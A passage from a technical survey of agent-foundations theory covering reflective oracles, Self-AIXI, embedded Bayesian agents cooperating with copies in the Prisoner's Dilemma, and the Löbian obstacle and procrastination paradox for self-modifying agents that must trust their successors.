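> There are limit-computable strategies π₁, …, πₙ such that, in any computable game with *n* players and for every ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is an ε-best response converges to 1.

Players can use Thompson sampling over the environments computable with a limit-computable reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues require prior weights that are estimable and sum to 1, because with the usual weights, drawing an environment could fail and leave the player with no policy to follow. The game need not consist of repeated rounds of a smaller game, and the players need not see one another's moves.

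The theorem's conclusion is weaker in some respects than the one for Bayesian players. The probability of an almost optimal response goes to 1, but there may never be a round after which every response is almost optimal. Also, "the best achievable" means the best from the history the player has reached. If one of the actions leads to zero reward forever, a Thompson sampler may try it, and after that every strategy is a best response. A Bayesian player's caution is a mistake only if the world is less dangerous than its prior suggests.

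The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players approach. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two Thompson samplers may end up always defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, since constant defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

### Do the players have to share an oracle?

All these theorems assume that every player uses the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it "hard to see" how to justify it. In a one-shot game, each player learns from the shared oracle what the others will do, and players with different oracles can fail to coordinate without ever finding out why. Learners have a chance to correct such errors. If Ann's oracle leads her to expect Bob on the left and he keeps going right, she will learn that he always goes right, because that hypothesis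 is computable and therefore in her hypothesis class whichever oracle she has.

Sharing an oracle matters for learners mainly because it ensures that each player's strategy is in the other's class. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires only this grain of truth, so the players could have different oracles if each could use their own to estimate the answer probabilities of the other's. Each player could then simulate the other's oracle, and the two classes would be the same. An opponent could also use no oracle, provided that its strategy is computable.

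The assumption fails badly if one oracle is stronger than the other. As we saw, the cutoff for the looping machine *L* can be any number, so Bob's oracle could have a cutoff whose digits encode all the answer probabilities of Ann's. Bob can then simulate Ann, but her hypotheses may not include him. In repeated Matching Pennies, suppose Ann cares only about the current round, and Bob calculates which move she is more likely to make and plays the opposite. He wins every round in which she is not exactly indifferent, and at least half of the others on average. However long they play, Ann never gives Bob's actual move a probability above 1/2. She is in the same position as Solomonoff's predictor in the contrarian world. Giving the players a shared oracle therefore assumes that they are equally powerful, which is the case the reflective agents were meant to model.

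Wyeth and colleagues suggest that a common oracle might be a reasonable model for members of one culture, or for the parts of a single mind. Because a reflective oracle can be computed in the limit, players could instead share the program that searches for one. With a fixed list of queries, this program always converges to the same oracle. But at any finite time its approximation could be wrong, and players who had run it for different lengths of time could disagree. The convergence theorems do not cover such players. Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real predictors will also have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another.

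## Agents that predict their own actions

The learners described so far have beliefs about every player except themselves. AIXI and its reflective variant keep hypotheses about their environment and choose their own later moves by planning, which means working out the best action for every situation that might arise. Two other designs also give the agent beliefs about its own behaviour. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, or strategy. The embedded Bayesian agent of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has a single set of hypotheses, each describing the agent and its surroundings together. The agent can therefore treat its own action as evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents that resemble it.

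### Self-AIXI

Like AIXI, Self-AIXI predicts its environment with a mixture ξ of environments. It also predicts its own actions with a mixture ζ of policies. It updates the weights in ξ on the observations and rewards it receives, and the weights in ζ on the actions it takes. In each round it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, using ξ to predict how the environment will respond and ζ to predict its own later actions.

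Although the agent optimises only its current action, it can come to act with long foresight. Suppose ζ at first predicts that the agent will act at random. The agent picks the best action for one step, so it does better than random. Once ζ has learned to predict this improved behaviour, choosing the best current action amounts to looking two steps ahead. ζ then learns to predict that behaviour too, which adds another step of foresight, and so on. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares the process to temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a program corrects its estimate of a situation's value using its estimate for the next situation.

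Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour under certain assumptions. One is that ζ comes to predict the agent's actions correctly. This follows from the dominance argument used for Solomonoff induction if ζ gives positive weight to the agent's actual policy. But that policy is defined in terms of ζ, so guaranteeing it positive weight is the grain of truth problem again, with the agent predicting itself instead of an opponent. Catt and colleagues left this problem open.

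Wyeth and colleagues close the gap with the method that solved the problem for several players. Both mixtures are computable with a reflective oracle, and ζ dominates every policy computable with one. The agent can therefore use the oracle to choose the action with the highest *Q*(*a*), so its own policy is among those ζ dominates. As a result, the agent's forecasts of its own actions converge to the true probabilities. With a limit-computable oracle, the whole agent is limit-computable.

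### A wrong belief about oneself

An agent can predict its own actions correctly and still act badly, so Catt and colleagues needed a further assumption, which they called "sensibly off-policy". It limits the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent expects if it acts as ζ predicts. Roughly, this gap must not be much larger after an arbitrary action than after the action ζ predicts. They conjectured that all reasonable hypothesis classes satisfy this assumption, except perhaps some exotic ones.

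An agent can miss a better reward because it wrongly predicts its own later actions. Suppose each episode begins with a choice between taking a reward of 0.1 and opening a door. Behind the door are two buttons, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing. The agent knows all this and cares only about the current episode. If it reached the buttons, it would press the one worth 1, since that needs only one step of foresight. But if ζ gives 95% of its weight to policies that press the other button, opening the door seems to be worth only 0.05, so the agent takes the 0.1. Because it never opens the door, it never gets evidence against this prediction, even though it correctly predicts every action it does take. Looking two steps ahead would be enough here, but for any fixed number of steps, a long enough row of doors leads to the same failure.

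*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that such failures happen with Solomonoff priors. For any fixed number of planning steps and any oracle, there are a computable environment and a reference machine for which the agent never converges to a best response to its own beliefs. The theorem refutes the conjecture and covers both Self-AIXI and the reflective-oracle version, where the agent's policy is certainly among its hypotheses. According to the paper, Wyeth had pointed to the same failure of Self-AIXI in a forum post, without a rigorous proof.

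One remedy is to let the number of planning steps grow without limit, but this gives up much of what made Self-AIXI attractive. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes exploration instead. The agent picks a random action with a small probability τ, and otherwise takes the action with the highest *Q*(*a*). In the example, it would now sometimes open the door and learn that it usually presses the right button. The paper claims that this agent ends up within ε of the optimum, without an assumption like the one Catt and colleagues made. The agent isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum itself, because it never stops taking random actions.

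### One model for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI predicts its own actions but does not model itself as part of its environment, so learning what it does never changes its beliefs about that environment. An embedded Bayesian agent replaces ξ and ζ with one mixture ρ over "universes". Each universe assigns probabilities to the agent's next action given the history, and to the next observation given the history and that action. The agent updates its beliefs about which universe it is in after each action and after each observation.

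The agent's forecast of what follows an action combines the action's effects within each universe with the evidence the action provides about which universe is the actual one. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under these conditional forecasts, which is a form of evidential decision theory. A causal version of the agent would treat its action as an intervention from outside and update only on observations.

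If the prior treats policy and environment as independent, each universe's weight is the product of its policy's weight and its environment's weight, and the embedded agent behaves exactly like one that models the two separately. Any difference between the agents must come from correlations in the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* measures the correlation for a given universe as the logarithm of the ratio of its weight to that product, and calls this the degree of functional similarity. Suppose there are two policies, "always cooperate" and "always defect", each with probability 1/2, and the other player is a copy of the agent with probability 1/2 and otherwise has an independently chosen policy. The universe in which both cooperate has weight 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375, compared with 0.25 under independence. The degree of similarity is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits, and the usual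 upper bound on total prediction error in this universe is lower by the same amount than under independence.

Such correlations arise if simple hypotheses get more weight. A universe with two agents that run the same program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs of the same length, because the description needs to include the program only once. The paper proves that a Solomonoff prior over universes is correlated for any choice of reference machine. Its examples include AI systems built from the same base model, organisms that share genes, and agents that have independently reached the same solution to a problem.

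### Two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Two embedded agents with the same program and the same prior play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The agents care only about the current round, so neither cooperates in order to be rewarded later. They do not know that they are copies. Each assigns prior probability α to the other having the same policy, and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same distribution.

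Let *m*ₖ be the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution defects in the first *k* rounds when its opponent does too. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has predicted the history with probability *m*ₖ, since one policy accounts for both players. The independent hypothesis needs two policies that both defect, which has probability *m*ₖ². The agent's probability that it faces a copy is therefore

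*c* = α / (α + (1 − α)*m*ₖ).

A copy will make the same choice as the agent, but the agent's choice is no evidence about what an independent player will do. The other player's probability of cooperating is therefore higher by *c* conditional on the agent cooperating than conditional on it defecting, so cooperating changes the agent's expected payoff by 2*c* − 1. The agent cooperates when *c* is above 1/2.

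If α is 0.2 and *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then *c* starts at 0.2 and rises to about 0.33, 0.45 and 0.56 after the first three rounds. Both agents defect in those rounds and cooperate from the fourth round on. But if *m*ₖ never fell below 0.3, *c* would stay below 0.46 and they would defect forever. In general, the copies eventually cooperate if α is greater than *m*/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the limit of *m*ₖ. If α is above 1/2, they cooperate from the start. The causal version of the agent always defects, for the same reason as the causal oracle agents.

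Cooperating on these terms is fairly safe against a stranger. The policies in the example are deterministic, so the first time the two players choose differently, the agent can rule out the copy hypothesis. It defects from then on, so it is exploited at most once.

The same reasoning applies to players that are similar but not identical. With these payoffs, an agent that conditions on its own action cooperates if doing so raises the other player's probability of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. If it expects the other player to match its choice 80% of the time, whether it cooperates or defects, cooperating raises that probability from 20% to 80%, a 60-point increase, so it cooperates. If it expects a match 70% of the time, the increase is only 40 points, so it defects.

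*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that simplicity favours a large α, because a universe with two identical agents has about half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity. This seems to count the saving twice, since the formula already gives a pair of copies the weight of one policy and an independent pair the product of two weights. α then only has to account for the difference between specifying "run this program twice" and "run these two programs". Each takes a few bits, and the difference depends on the reference machine. The value of *m* also depends on the reference machine, and is large if "always defect" has a very short description. Simplicity gives the copy hypothesis non-negligible weight, but whether the copies ever cooperate can still depend on the language the programs are written in.

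### Universes that contain such agents

The example is small enough that one can check by hand that the agents' real policies are among their hypotheses. A general theory needs a class of universes that contains every computable universe and also the universes inhabited by agents that reason about the class. An ordinary Solomonoff mixture over universes does not meet this requirement. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studied an agent with such a mixture and found that the agent's behaviour lies outside its own hypotheses, so it fails to learn from some sequences of actions and observations.

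A reflective oracle also solves this problem, using machines that generate whole universes instead of environments. An embedded agent that plans over an unlimited horizon with this mixture is computable with the oracle. If several such agents interact in an environment that is also computable with the oracle, the resulting universe is in the class.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds a second construction because completion gives arbitrary probabilities to machines that run forever, and these probabilities enter the mixture. They don't harm predictions in computable universes, but they have nothing to do with simplicity. The second construction instead uses an oracle for the mixture itself, ρ. Given a history *h*, a bit *b* and a rational number *p*, the oracle reports whether ρ(*b* | *h*), the probability that the next bit is *b*, is above *p*, and it may randomize when the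 two are equal. The mixture ρ is taken over all suitable machines that query this same oracle, so the definition is again circular. The paper proves that a consistent solution exists for every lower semicomputable prior that gives each machine some weight, and it calls the resulting ρ a reflective universal inductor. Nobody has shown whether the solution is unique.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
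|---|---|---|
| What the oracle answers questions about | The output of any machine | The forecasts of one mixture |
| Probability lost when a machine runs forever | Goes to 0 or 1, as the oracle chooses | Stays missing |
| Priors | Agents can have different ones | All agents share one |
| Oracle calls for each output bit | No limit | A limit that the machine sets before its first call |
| Planning | Unlimited horizon | A finite horizon, which can grow |

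The inductor's definition limits oracle calls to make up for the lack of a completion. Consider a version of the machine *W*, which calls the oracle until it gets the answer 0 and then outputs 1. Suppose each call asks whether ρ gives the first bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, and the prior gives *W* a weight of 0.9 and all other machines together 0.1. If the oracle answers 0 with any positive probability, *W* eventually outputs 1, so ρ's probability is at least 0.9 and the oracle should always answer 1. If the oracle always answers 1, *W* runs forever, so ρ's probability is at most 0.1 and the oracle should always answer 0. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by treating *W* as if it had output 1 when it runs forever. The inductor cannot do this, so its definition excludes machines like *W*.

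With a limited number of calls, an agent cannot compute exact values or plan infinitely far ahead. Instead, it can look *k*ₜ steps ahead in round *t* and accept any action whose value is within εₜ of the best, so it never has to recognise an exact tie. The paper proves that such agents belong to universes in their own class. If *k*ₜ goes to infinity and εₜ to zero, the agent also avoids the trap of the unopened door, because it looks further ahead over time.

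### Embedded equilibria

Once each agent's universe is among its hypotheses, it learns to predict both itself and the others. Kalai and Lehrer's players end up near a Nash equilibrium under this condition, but two copies that cooperate in every round of the example are nowhere near one, because each could gain by defecting while the other's policy stayed the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore defines another equilibrium. Policies and beliefs form a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent's policy is best according to its own conditional forecasts, and those forecasts give the right probabilities to everything that actually happens. In the ε-version, the forecasts may be off by ε. The main convergence theorem concerns repeated games in which every player sees all the moves and knows its own payoffs:

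Suppose each agent's mixture dominates the true universe and gives every history a positive probability. Then for every ε > 0 there is a round after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game.

If the agents' beliefs about policies and environments are independent, this equilibrium reduces to the one in Kalai and Lehrer's result. If all the agents have the same mixture, their play also comes close to an "embedded equilibrium", in which they agree about what would follow each action that nobody takes. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some choice of these shared beliefs. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

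The theorem has a counterpart for unknown games in which the players see different things. In these games, agents with a reflective oracle converge to a version of the equilibrium that allows for correlations between their private histories. But the concept rules out very little in this setting. The paper proves that for any environment and any deterministic policies, however bad, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Dogmatic beliefs like Bob's in Matching Pennies are enough. The subjective form of Nash equilibrium rules out just as little. The agents' behavior therefore depends almost entirely on their priors.

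Cooperation in this setting also does not require an embedded agent. An agent with ordinary hypotheses can give the weight α to an environment that copies its move, and it then cooperates under the same condition on α as before. The paper replies that this agent is wrong about causation, since the other player does not copy its move, and that convenience is the only reason to give such an environment a large α. The embedded agent's hypothesis is at least true when the players are real copies.

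### What would have followed

Conditioning on an action requires the action to have positive probability. A learning agent can ensure this by including in its mixture a universe in which everything happens at random. In the limit, however, an agent that always cooperates gives defection probability 0, so the definition of equilibrium uses limits of conditional probabilities. Let ρᵣ give probability 1 − εᵣ to mutual cooperation and εᵣ to mutual defection, where εᵣ shrinks to 0. Conditional on one player defecting, the other defects with probability 1 for every *r*, so the limit is also 1. Defecting then looks worse than cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

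We could equally have put εᵣ on the outcome in which the agent defects and the other cooperates. The limit of ρᵣ would be the same, with mutual cooperation certain, but defecting would look better, so the equilibrium would no longer exist. Nothing that happens distinguishes the two sets of beliefs. Drescher's version of the 5-and-10 puzzle allowed the same free choice of beliefs.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* deals with this in its embedded equilibrium by taking the missing conditional probabilities from a prior over the allowed universes. This prior may come from nature, as with genetic relatives, or from a designer, as when an AI system trains against copies of itself. This makes the assumption explicit but doesn't derive it from anything the agents observe. The prior has the same role as World(*a*) had for the causal oracle agents.

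The paper gives two reasons for conditioning on one's own action. Conditioning allows forms of cooperation that causal reasoning rules out, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not readily represent interventions. Neither reason shows that an agent ought to treat its choice as evidence. The first appeals only to the results of conditioning, and a causal decision theorist would reply that each copy still does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The paper refers to a longer defence of evidential decision theory by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, which includes cases where causal reasoners make choices that are inconsistent over time.

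The paper's convergence theorem also implies that this cooperation is fragile. Suppose each copy sometimes acts at random, as the exploring version of Self-AIXI does, and the two randomize independently. Each then repeatedly defects by chance and usually sees the other cooperate in the same round. If the true universe is still among an agent's hypotheses, its forecasts conditional on defecting converge to the truth, which is that the other's move in a given round does not depend on its own. The gap between the two conditional probabilities shrinks to 0, and once it is below 1/2 the agent prefers to defect. At least in this game, the random actions that would correct an agent's mistaken beliefs about itself would also end its cooperation with its copy, unless the copies' random choices were correlated too. The paper leaves exploration by embedded agents to future work.

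## Trusting successors and the procrastination paradox

Self-AIXI and the embedded agents predict their own later actions but never rewrite their own programs. An agent that can rewrite itself has to decide whether to trust a successor before seeing what the successor does. This problem motivated the 2013 workshop. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* describes the aim as making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable, even if those versions are far more intelligent than the agent. An agent can't work out in advance what such a successor will do, so it has to base its trust on how the successor makes decisions.

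### The Löbian obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent with a safe default action and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof, in some formal theory *T*, that its expected utility is at least that of the default. The agent checks the proof, takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default. Anyone who believes that *T* proves only truths can see that this agent does at least as well as its default.

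Now suppose the suggestion is to create a successor of the same design, with a default at least as good as the current one. The agent needs a proof in *T* that the successor will do at least as well as the successor's own default. The natural argument is:

1. The successor will either take its default or take an action for which it has a proof in *T* that the action is at least as good.
2. If *T* proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is.
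3. So in either case the successor does at least as well as its default.

The first step follows from the successor's code. The second has to cover every action, because the agent doesn't know which proofs the successor will find. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove the second step for an action only if it already proves that the action is at least as good as the default. *T* would therefore have to prove that no action is worse than the default. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*.

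It also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. If the machine continues unchanged, it remains a Gödel machine with the same theory, which it cannot prove consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that the best possible policy is a good idea. The machine can't rule out that an inconsistency would lead it to adopt that policy if it continued unchanged, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

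A simple way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ together with the statement that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, which can approve one that uses *T*₅. After seven rewrites the chain reaches *T*₀, and an agent that uses *T*₀ can't approve another successor this way.

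### The procrastination theorem

If the numbering runs upwards instead, so that each *T*ₙ proves the soundness of *T*ₙ₊₁, the chain has no end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed a series like this from consistent theories, but some of what those theories prove is false. Any such series has this defect:

> Suppose that *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂, … is an infinite series of theories extending Peano arithmetic, and that each proves the soundness of the next. Then all of them have only nonstandard models.

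In *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Yudkowsky credits the theorem to Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. The ordinary whole numbers are not a model of any *T*ₙ, so each *T*ₙ proves something false about them.

The procrastination paradox gets its name from an agent that wants a button pressed at some point but doesn't care when. The agent can press it now, or do nothing and face the same choice in the next round, running the same code. It reasons that if it waits, then in the next round it will either press or have found an argument that someone will press later. It concludes that someone will press the button either way, so it can wait. The same reasoning works in every round, so the agent never presses.

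This story also gives a proof of the theorem. Suppose there is an agent for each *n*. Agent *n* waits if *T*ₙ proves that some later agent presses, and presses otherwise. The diagonal lemma allows this circular definition.

1. *T*ₙ proves that agent *n* + 1 either presses or waits. If it waits, *T*ₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after it presses, and *T*ₙ proves that *T*ₙ₊₁ is sound. So *T*ₙ proves that some agent after *n* presses.
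2. This is agent *n*'s condition for waiting, so agent *n* waits.
3. The same holds for every *n*, so nobody ever presses, and what *T*ₙ proved in the first step is false.

Every model of *T*ₙ contains an agent that presses the button, but that agent's number is larger than every ordinary natural number. A reader of Yudkowsky's note observed that the proof assumes a formula of arithmetic can define the series of theories. This is not a real restriction, because an agent has to be able to write down its successors' theories.

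An agent that uses ZFC in every round does press the button if pressing is its default, because it can't prove that its later self will act well and so can't justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox", so removing the obstacle risks bringing the paradox back.

### The paradox in probabilistic logic

In Christiano's logic, an agent and its successor can use the same distribution *P*. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the procrastination paradox affects this system "in almost the same form" as systems based on proof. They cite a short technical report by Fallenstein, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, which MIRI (2014) mentioned when it announced their paper. A version of the paradox follows directly from the outer reflection principle.

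Suppose each agent presses the button unless it is at least 90% confident that a later agent will. Let Later(*n*) be the sentence "some agent after agent *n* presses", and let Press(*n*) be equivalent to Pr(⌜Later(*n*)⌝) < 0.9. Suppose *P*(Later(*n*)) is below 0.9 for some *n*.

1. Later(*n* + 1) implies Later(*n*), so *P*(Later(*n* + 1)) is also below 0.9.
2. By outer reflection, *P* gives probability 1 to Pr(⌜Later(*n* + 1)⌝) < 0.9, and therefore to Press(*n* + 1).
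3. Press(*n* + 1) implies Later(*n*), so *P*(Later(*n*)) is 1, which is a contradiction.

So for every *P* that obeys outer reflection, each agent is at least 90% confident that another agent will press the button, and none of them presses it.

Each agent can even be certain that a later agent will press, although none does. To show this, we repeat the existence proof for *P*, keeping only distributions that give probability 1 to Later(*n*) for every *n*. The sentences in *R*(*P*) then place Pr(⌜Later(*n*)⌝) near 1 for every standard *n*, so no standard agent presses. Any finite set of these sentences concerns only finitely many agents, so it holds in a model where a much later agent presses. By compactness, some model satisfies all of the sentences, and the agent that presses in it has a nonstandard number. The correspondence therefore still has nonempty values, and a fixed point exists.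 The resulting *P* is another example of the failure of Gaifman's condition.

### The paradox with a reflective oracle

For oracle agents, let *A*ᵢ be the machine that outputs 1 if agent *i* presses, and let *B*ᵢ be a machine meant to output 1 if agent *i* or any later agent presses. We write *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ for their probabilities of outputting 1. Each agent's utility is 1 if anyone ever presses and 0 otherwise, so pressing is worth 1 to agent *i* and waiting is worth *b*ᵢ₊₁. The machine that compares the two actions outputs 1 with probability

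(1 − *b*ᵢ₊₁ + 1)/2 = 1 − *b*ᵢ₊₁/2.

If *b*ᵢ₊₁ is less than 1, this is above 1/2 and agent *i* must press. If *b*ᵢ₊₁ is 1, the two actions are tied and the oracle may choose either.

The obvious program for *B*ᵢ runs *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ₊₁ and outputs 1 if either of them does. But *B*ᵢ₊₁ would run *B*ᵢ₊₂, and so on without end. We therefore let *B*ᵢ apply Eisenstat's conversion to this program. *B*ᵢ then asks the oracle about the program instead of running it, and halts with probability 1. Since separate runs are independent,

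*b*ᵢ = 1 − (1 − *a*ᵢ)(1 − *b*ᵢ₊₁).

The paradox now follows in a few steps:

1. Suppose *b*ᵢ is less than 1 for some *i*. By the equation, *b*ᵢ₊₁ is at most *b*ᵢ, so it is also less than 1.
2. Agent *i* must therefore press, so *a*ᵢ is 1.
3. The equation then makes *b*ᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. So *b*ᵢ is 1 for every *i*.
4. Every agent therefore faces a tie, and the oracle may make every *a*ᵢ equal to 0.
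5. The equation then reduces to *b*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ₊₁, which holds because both are 1.

These machines query the oracle only about one another, so we can extend the answers they receive to a complete reflective oracle. With this oracle, every *B*ᵢ outputs 1 although no agent presses the button. With another reflective oracle, every agent presses it, so the reflection conditions allow procrastination here but don't require it.

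The oracle is correct about every machine, since *B*₀ does output 1, but this output does not show that anyone presses the button. When nobody presses, the equations allow any constant value for the *b*ᵢ, so the infinite chain of machines *B*ᵢ behaves like a truth-teller sentence. The agents would press if the value were below 1, so 1 is the only constant consistent with nobody pressing, even though the correct value is then 0. Replacing *B*ᵢ with a program that runs the agents one after another until one presses does not help, because if nobody presses, the program runs forever and the oracle may treat it as if it had output 1.

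### Discounting the future

Fallenstein suggested restricting the agents to utilities in which sufficiently late actions make little difference. Suppose each round of delay multiplies the value of pressing by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Let *v*ᵢ be the expected value, measured from round *i*, of reaching that round before anyone has pressed. Pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth γ*v*ᵢ₊₁, so

*v*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + (1 − *a*ᵢ)γ*v*ᵢ₊₁.

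No value can exceed 1, so waiting is worth at most γ. The comparison machine therefore outputs 1 with probability at least 1 − γ/2, which is 0.55 for γ = 0.9 and 0.5005 for γ = 0.999. This bound is above 1/2 for every γ < 1, so every reflective oracle makes the agent press in the first round.

Discounting also rules out the self-supporting belief. If nobody pressed, *v*ᵢ₊₁ would have to equal *v*ᵢ/γ. With γ = 0.9, a value of 0.5 would rise above 1 within seven rounds, which is impossible, so the only consistent value is 0. Without discounting, a positive value can stay the same in every round.

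However, the result depends on where the world program applies the discount. Suppose it measures utility from round 0, so that pressing in round *i* is worth γⁱ, and passes on the next round's value when the agent waits. Let *w*ᵢ be the expected utility on reaching round *i*. If nobody presses, the condition is *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₊₁, with no factor of γ, so every *w*ᵢ can be 1. In round 0, pressing and waiting both seem to be worth 1, so the oracle may make the agent wait. In every later round, pressing is worth less than 1 and waiting still seems to be worth 1, so the agent must wait. Never pressing is therefore still a solution, because the agents expect a utility of 1, which no press after round 0 could give them.

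To exclude this solution, the program has to apply γ at every step. For instance, it can stop and return 0 with probability 1 − γ after each round without a press. It then halts with probability 1 even if nobody presses, so its output probabilities depend only on what the agents do. Probabilistic logic does not need this precaution if *T* proves that pressing after round *n* is worth at most γⁿ⁺¹. Under a coherent *P*, waiting is then worth at most γⁿ⁺¹, which is less than the γⁿ from pressing in round *n*. A press in a nonstandard round adds less than any standard positive amount.

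### Goals that allow lasting trust

Discounting also helps agents that rely on proofs, because it turns their goal into one for which a weaker kind of trust is enough. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a series of theories found with Christiano. Each theory *T*ₙ is Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom: "If *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then *T*ₙ₊₁ is consistent."

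For any particular *n*, Peano arithmetic can check that *n* doesn't encode a proof that ZFC is inconsistent, so *T*ₙ proves that *T*ₙ₊₁ is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove that no *n* encodes such a proof, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. Without the condition about *n*, Peano arithmetic could prove that every theory in the series proves the next one consistent, and an argument like Löb's would then show that *T*₀ is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, including the condition ensures that every *T*ₙ is consistent and proves only truths.

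A consistent theory can be trusted on claims such as "for every *t*, the world still exists in round *t*", provided that a program can check each round. If such a claim were false, it would fail in some round, and Peano arithmetic could verify the failure. A theory that had proved the claim would then be inconsistent. *T*ₙ can therefore prove that whenever *T*ₙ₊₁ proves a claim of this form, the claim is true, and an agent whose goal is never to destroy the world can approve successors forever. Later theories prove no more than earlier ones, but Fallenstein shows that from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a measure of a theory's strength.

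"Someone presses the button within 100 rounds" has this form, but "someone eventually presses the button" does not. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of discounted utilities also has this form. To prove that an action is at least as good as the default, it is enough to show that, for all *t* and *t*′, the action's discounted utility up to round *t*, plus the most that later rounds could add, is at least the default's discounted utility up to round *t*′. If the utilities and discount factors are rational and computable, a program can check this inequality for any given *t* and *t*′.

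One commenter objected that such a series could never be useful, because any computable sequence of theories can be collapsed into a single theory. Fallenstein replied that *T*₀ is already that single theory, since it proves everything the later ones prove, but said this is no reason to use it for everything. Adding the axiom "*T*₀ is consistent" to *T*₀ gives a stronger theory, so always preferring the stronger theory would rule out every sound one. An agent that uses *T*₀ also has a reason to build a successor that uses *T*₁, since it can't justify building one that uses *T*₀.

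### Is endless delay too artificial to matter?

In the discussion of the oracle version, one reader found the paradox hard to take seriously because many methods of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems and nobody expects to face one. The paradox disappears if the chain of agents ends. In the last round, waiting is worth nothing, so the agent must press the button. Earlier agents may leave the task to that agent, and they are right to expect that it will be done.

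The reply was that people immediately see that an agent has to press the button at some point, so a theory without this conclusion doesn't capture how people reason about infinite situations. The mistake also occurs in other problems. The first theory in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's series proves that standard set theory is inconsistent. An agent using that theory would expect a program searching for a contradiction in set theory to find one, and might wait for the result. Discounting would limit how long the agent was willing to wait, but wouldn't correct its false belief.

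This reply seems right, but the danger is narrower than "unsound" suggests. As just argued, a consistent theory can't be wrong when it proves that something checkable never happens. Its errors are false claims that something eventually happens, and a deadline or a discount protects the agent from many of these.

Discounting has its own drawback, since it changes what the agent wants. If each good year of a civilisation counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the first 459 years contain more than 99% of the value of an endless future. The agent would then value a civilisation that ends after 459 years almost as much as one that never ends. One participant thought continuous utilities might solve the problem, but raised a similar doubt about whether we should want them.

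### How much of the original goal the constructions met

The aim was an agent that could approve successors as capable as itself, on general grounds, without limit and without false beliefs. Probabilistic logic achieves part of this. Suppose a successor uses the same *P* and takes an action only if it is more than 99% likely to be safe. Let φ be the sentence that a particular action is safe. If *P*(φ) is above 0.99, *P* assigns probability 1 to the action passing the successor's test, so the agent can condition on that and still consider the action more than 99% likely to be safe. If *P*(φ) is below 0.99, *P* assigns probability 0 to the action passing.

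At exactly 0.99, this trust can fail completely. Let φ be equivalent to Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ 0.99. The argument used for *G* shows that *P*(φ) is 0.99, so there is a 1% chance that the test is passed. Conditional on the test being passed, φ is certainly false.

Apart from such ties, the agent can check finitely many possible actions one at a time, and the successor doesn't need a weaker system. The agent still lacks a single principle that covers every statement its successor might rely on. The inner reflection principle would provide one, but *P* assigns probability 0 to the conjunction of that principle and *P*'s own coherence.

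Oracle agents can judge a successor of equal power with one oracle call, as long as the world program halts with probability 1. Their power doesn't decrease from one generation to the next, and their expectations are correct over a finite chain. But their trust comes from the oracle, which no program can replace, rather than from an argument about the successor's design. Over an endless chain without discounting, both reflective oracles and probabilistic truth predicates allow every agent to be certain of something that never happens.

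More recent work on trust in successors uses neither construction. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, as Armstrong had observed, and look for positive results. They consider agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. If such an agent chooses a whole policy at once, and utility depends only on outward behaviour, then it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every policy that involves self-modification, another behaves the same way without it. Demski et al. find this result unsatisfying because an agent that chooses its whole policy at once has no later decision to trust.

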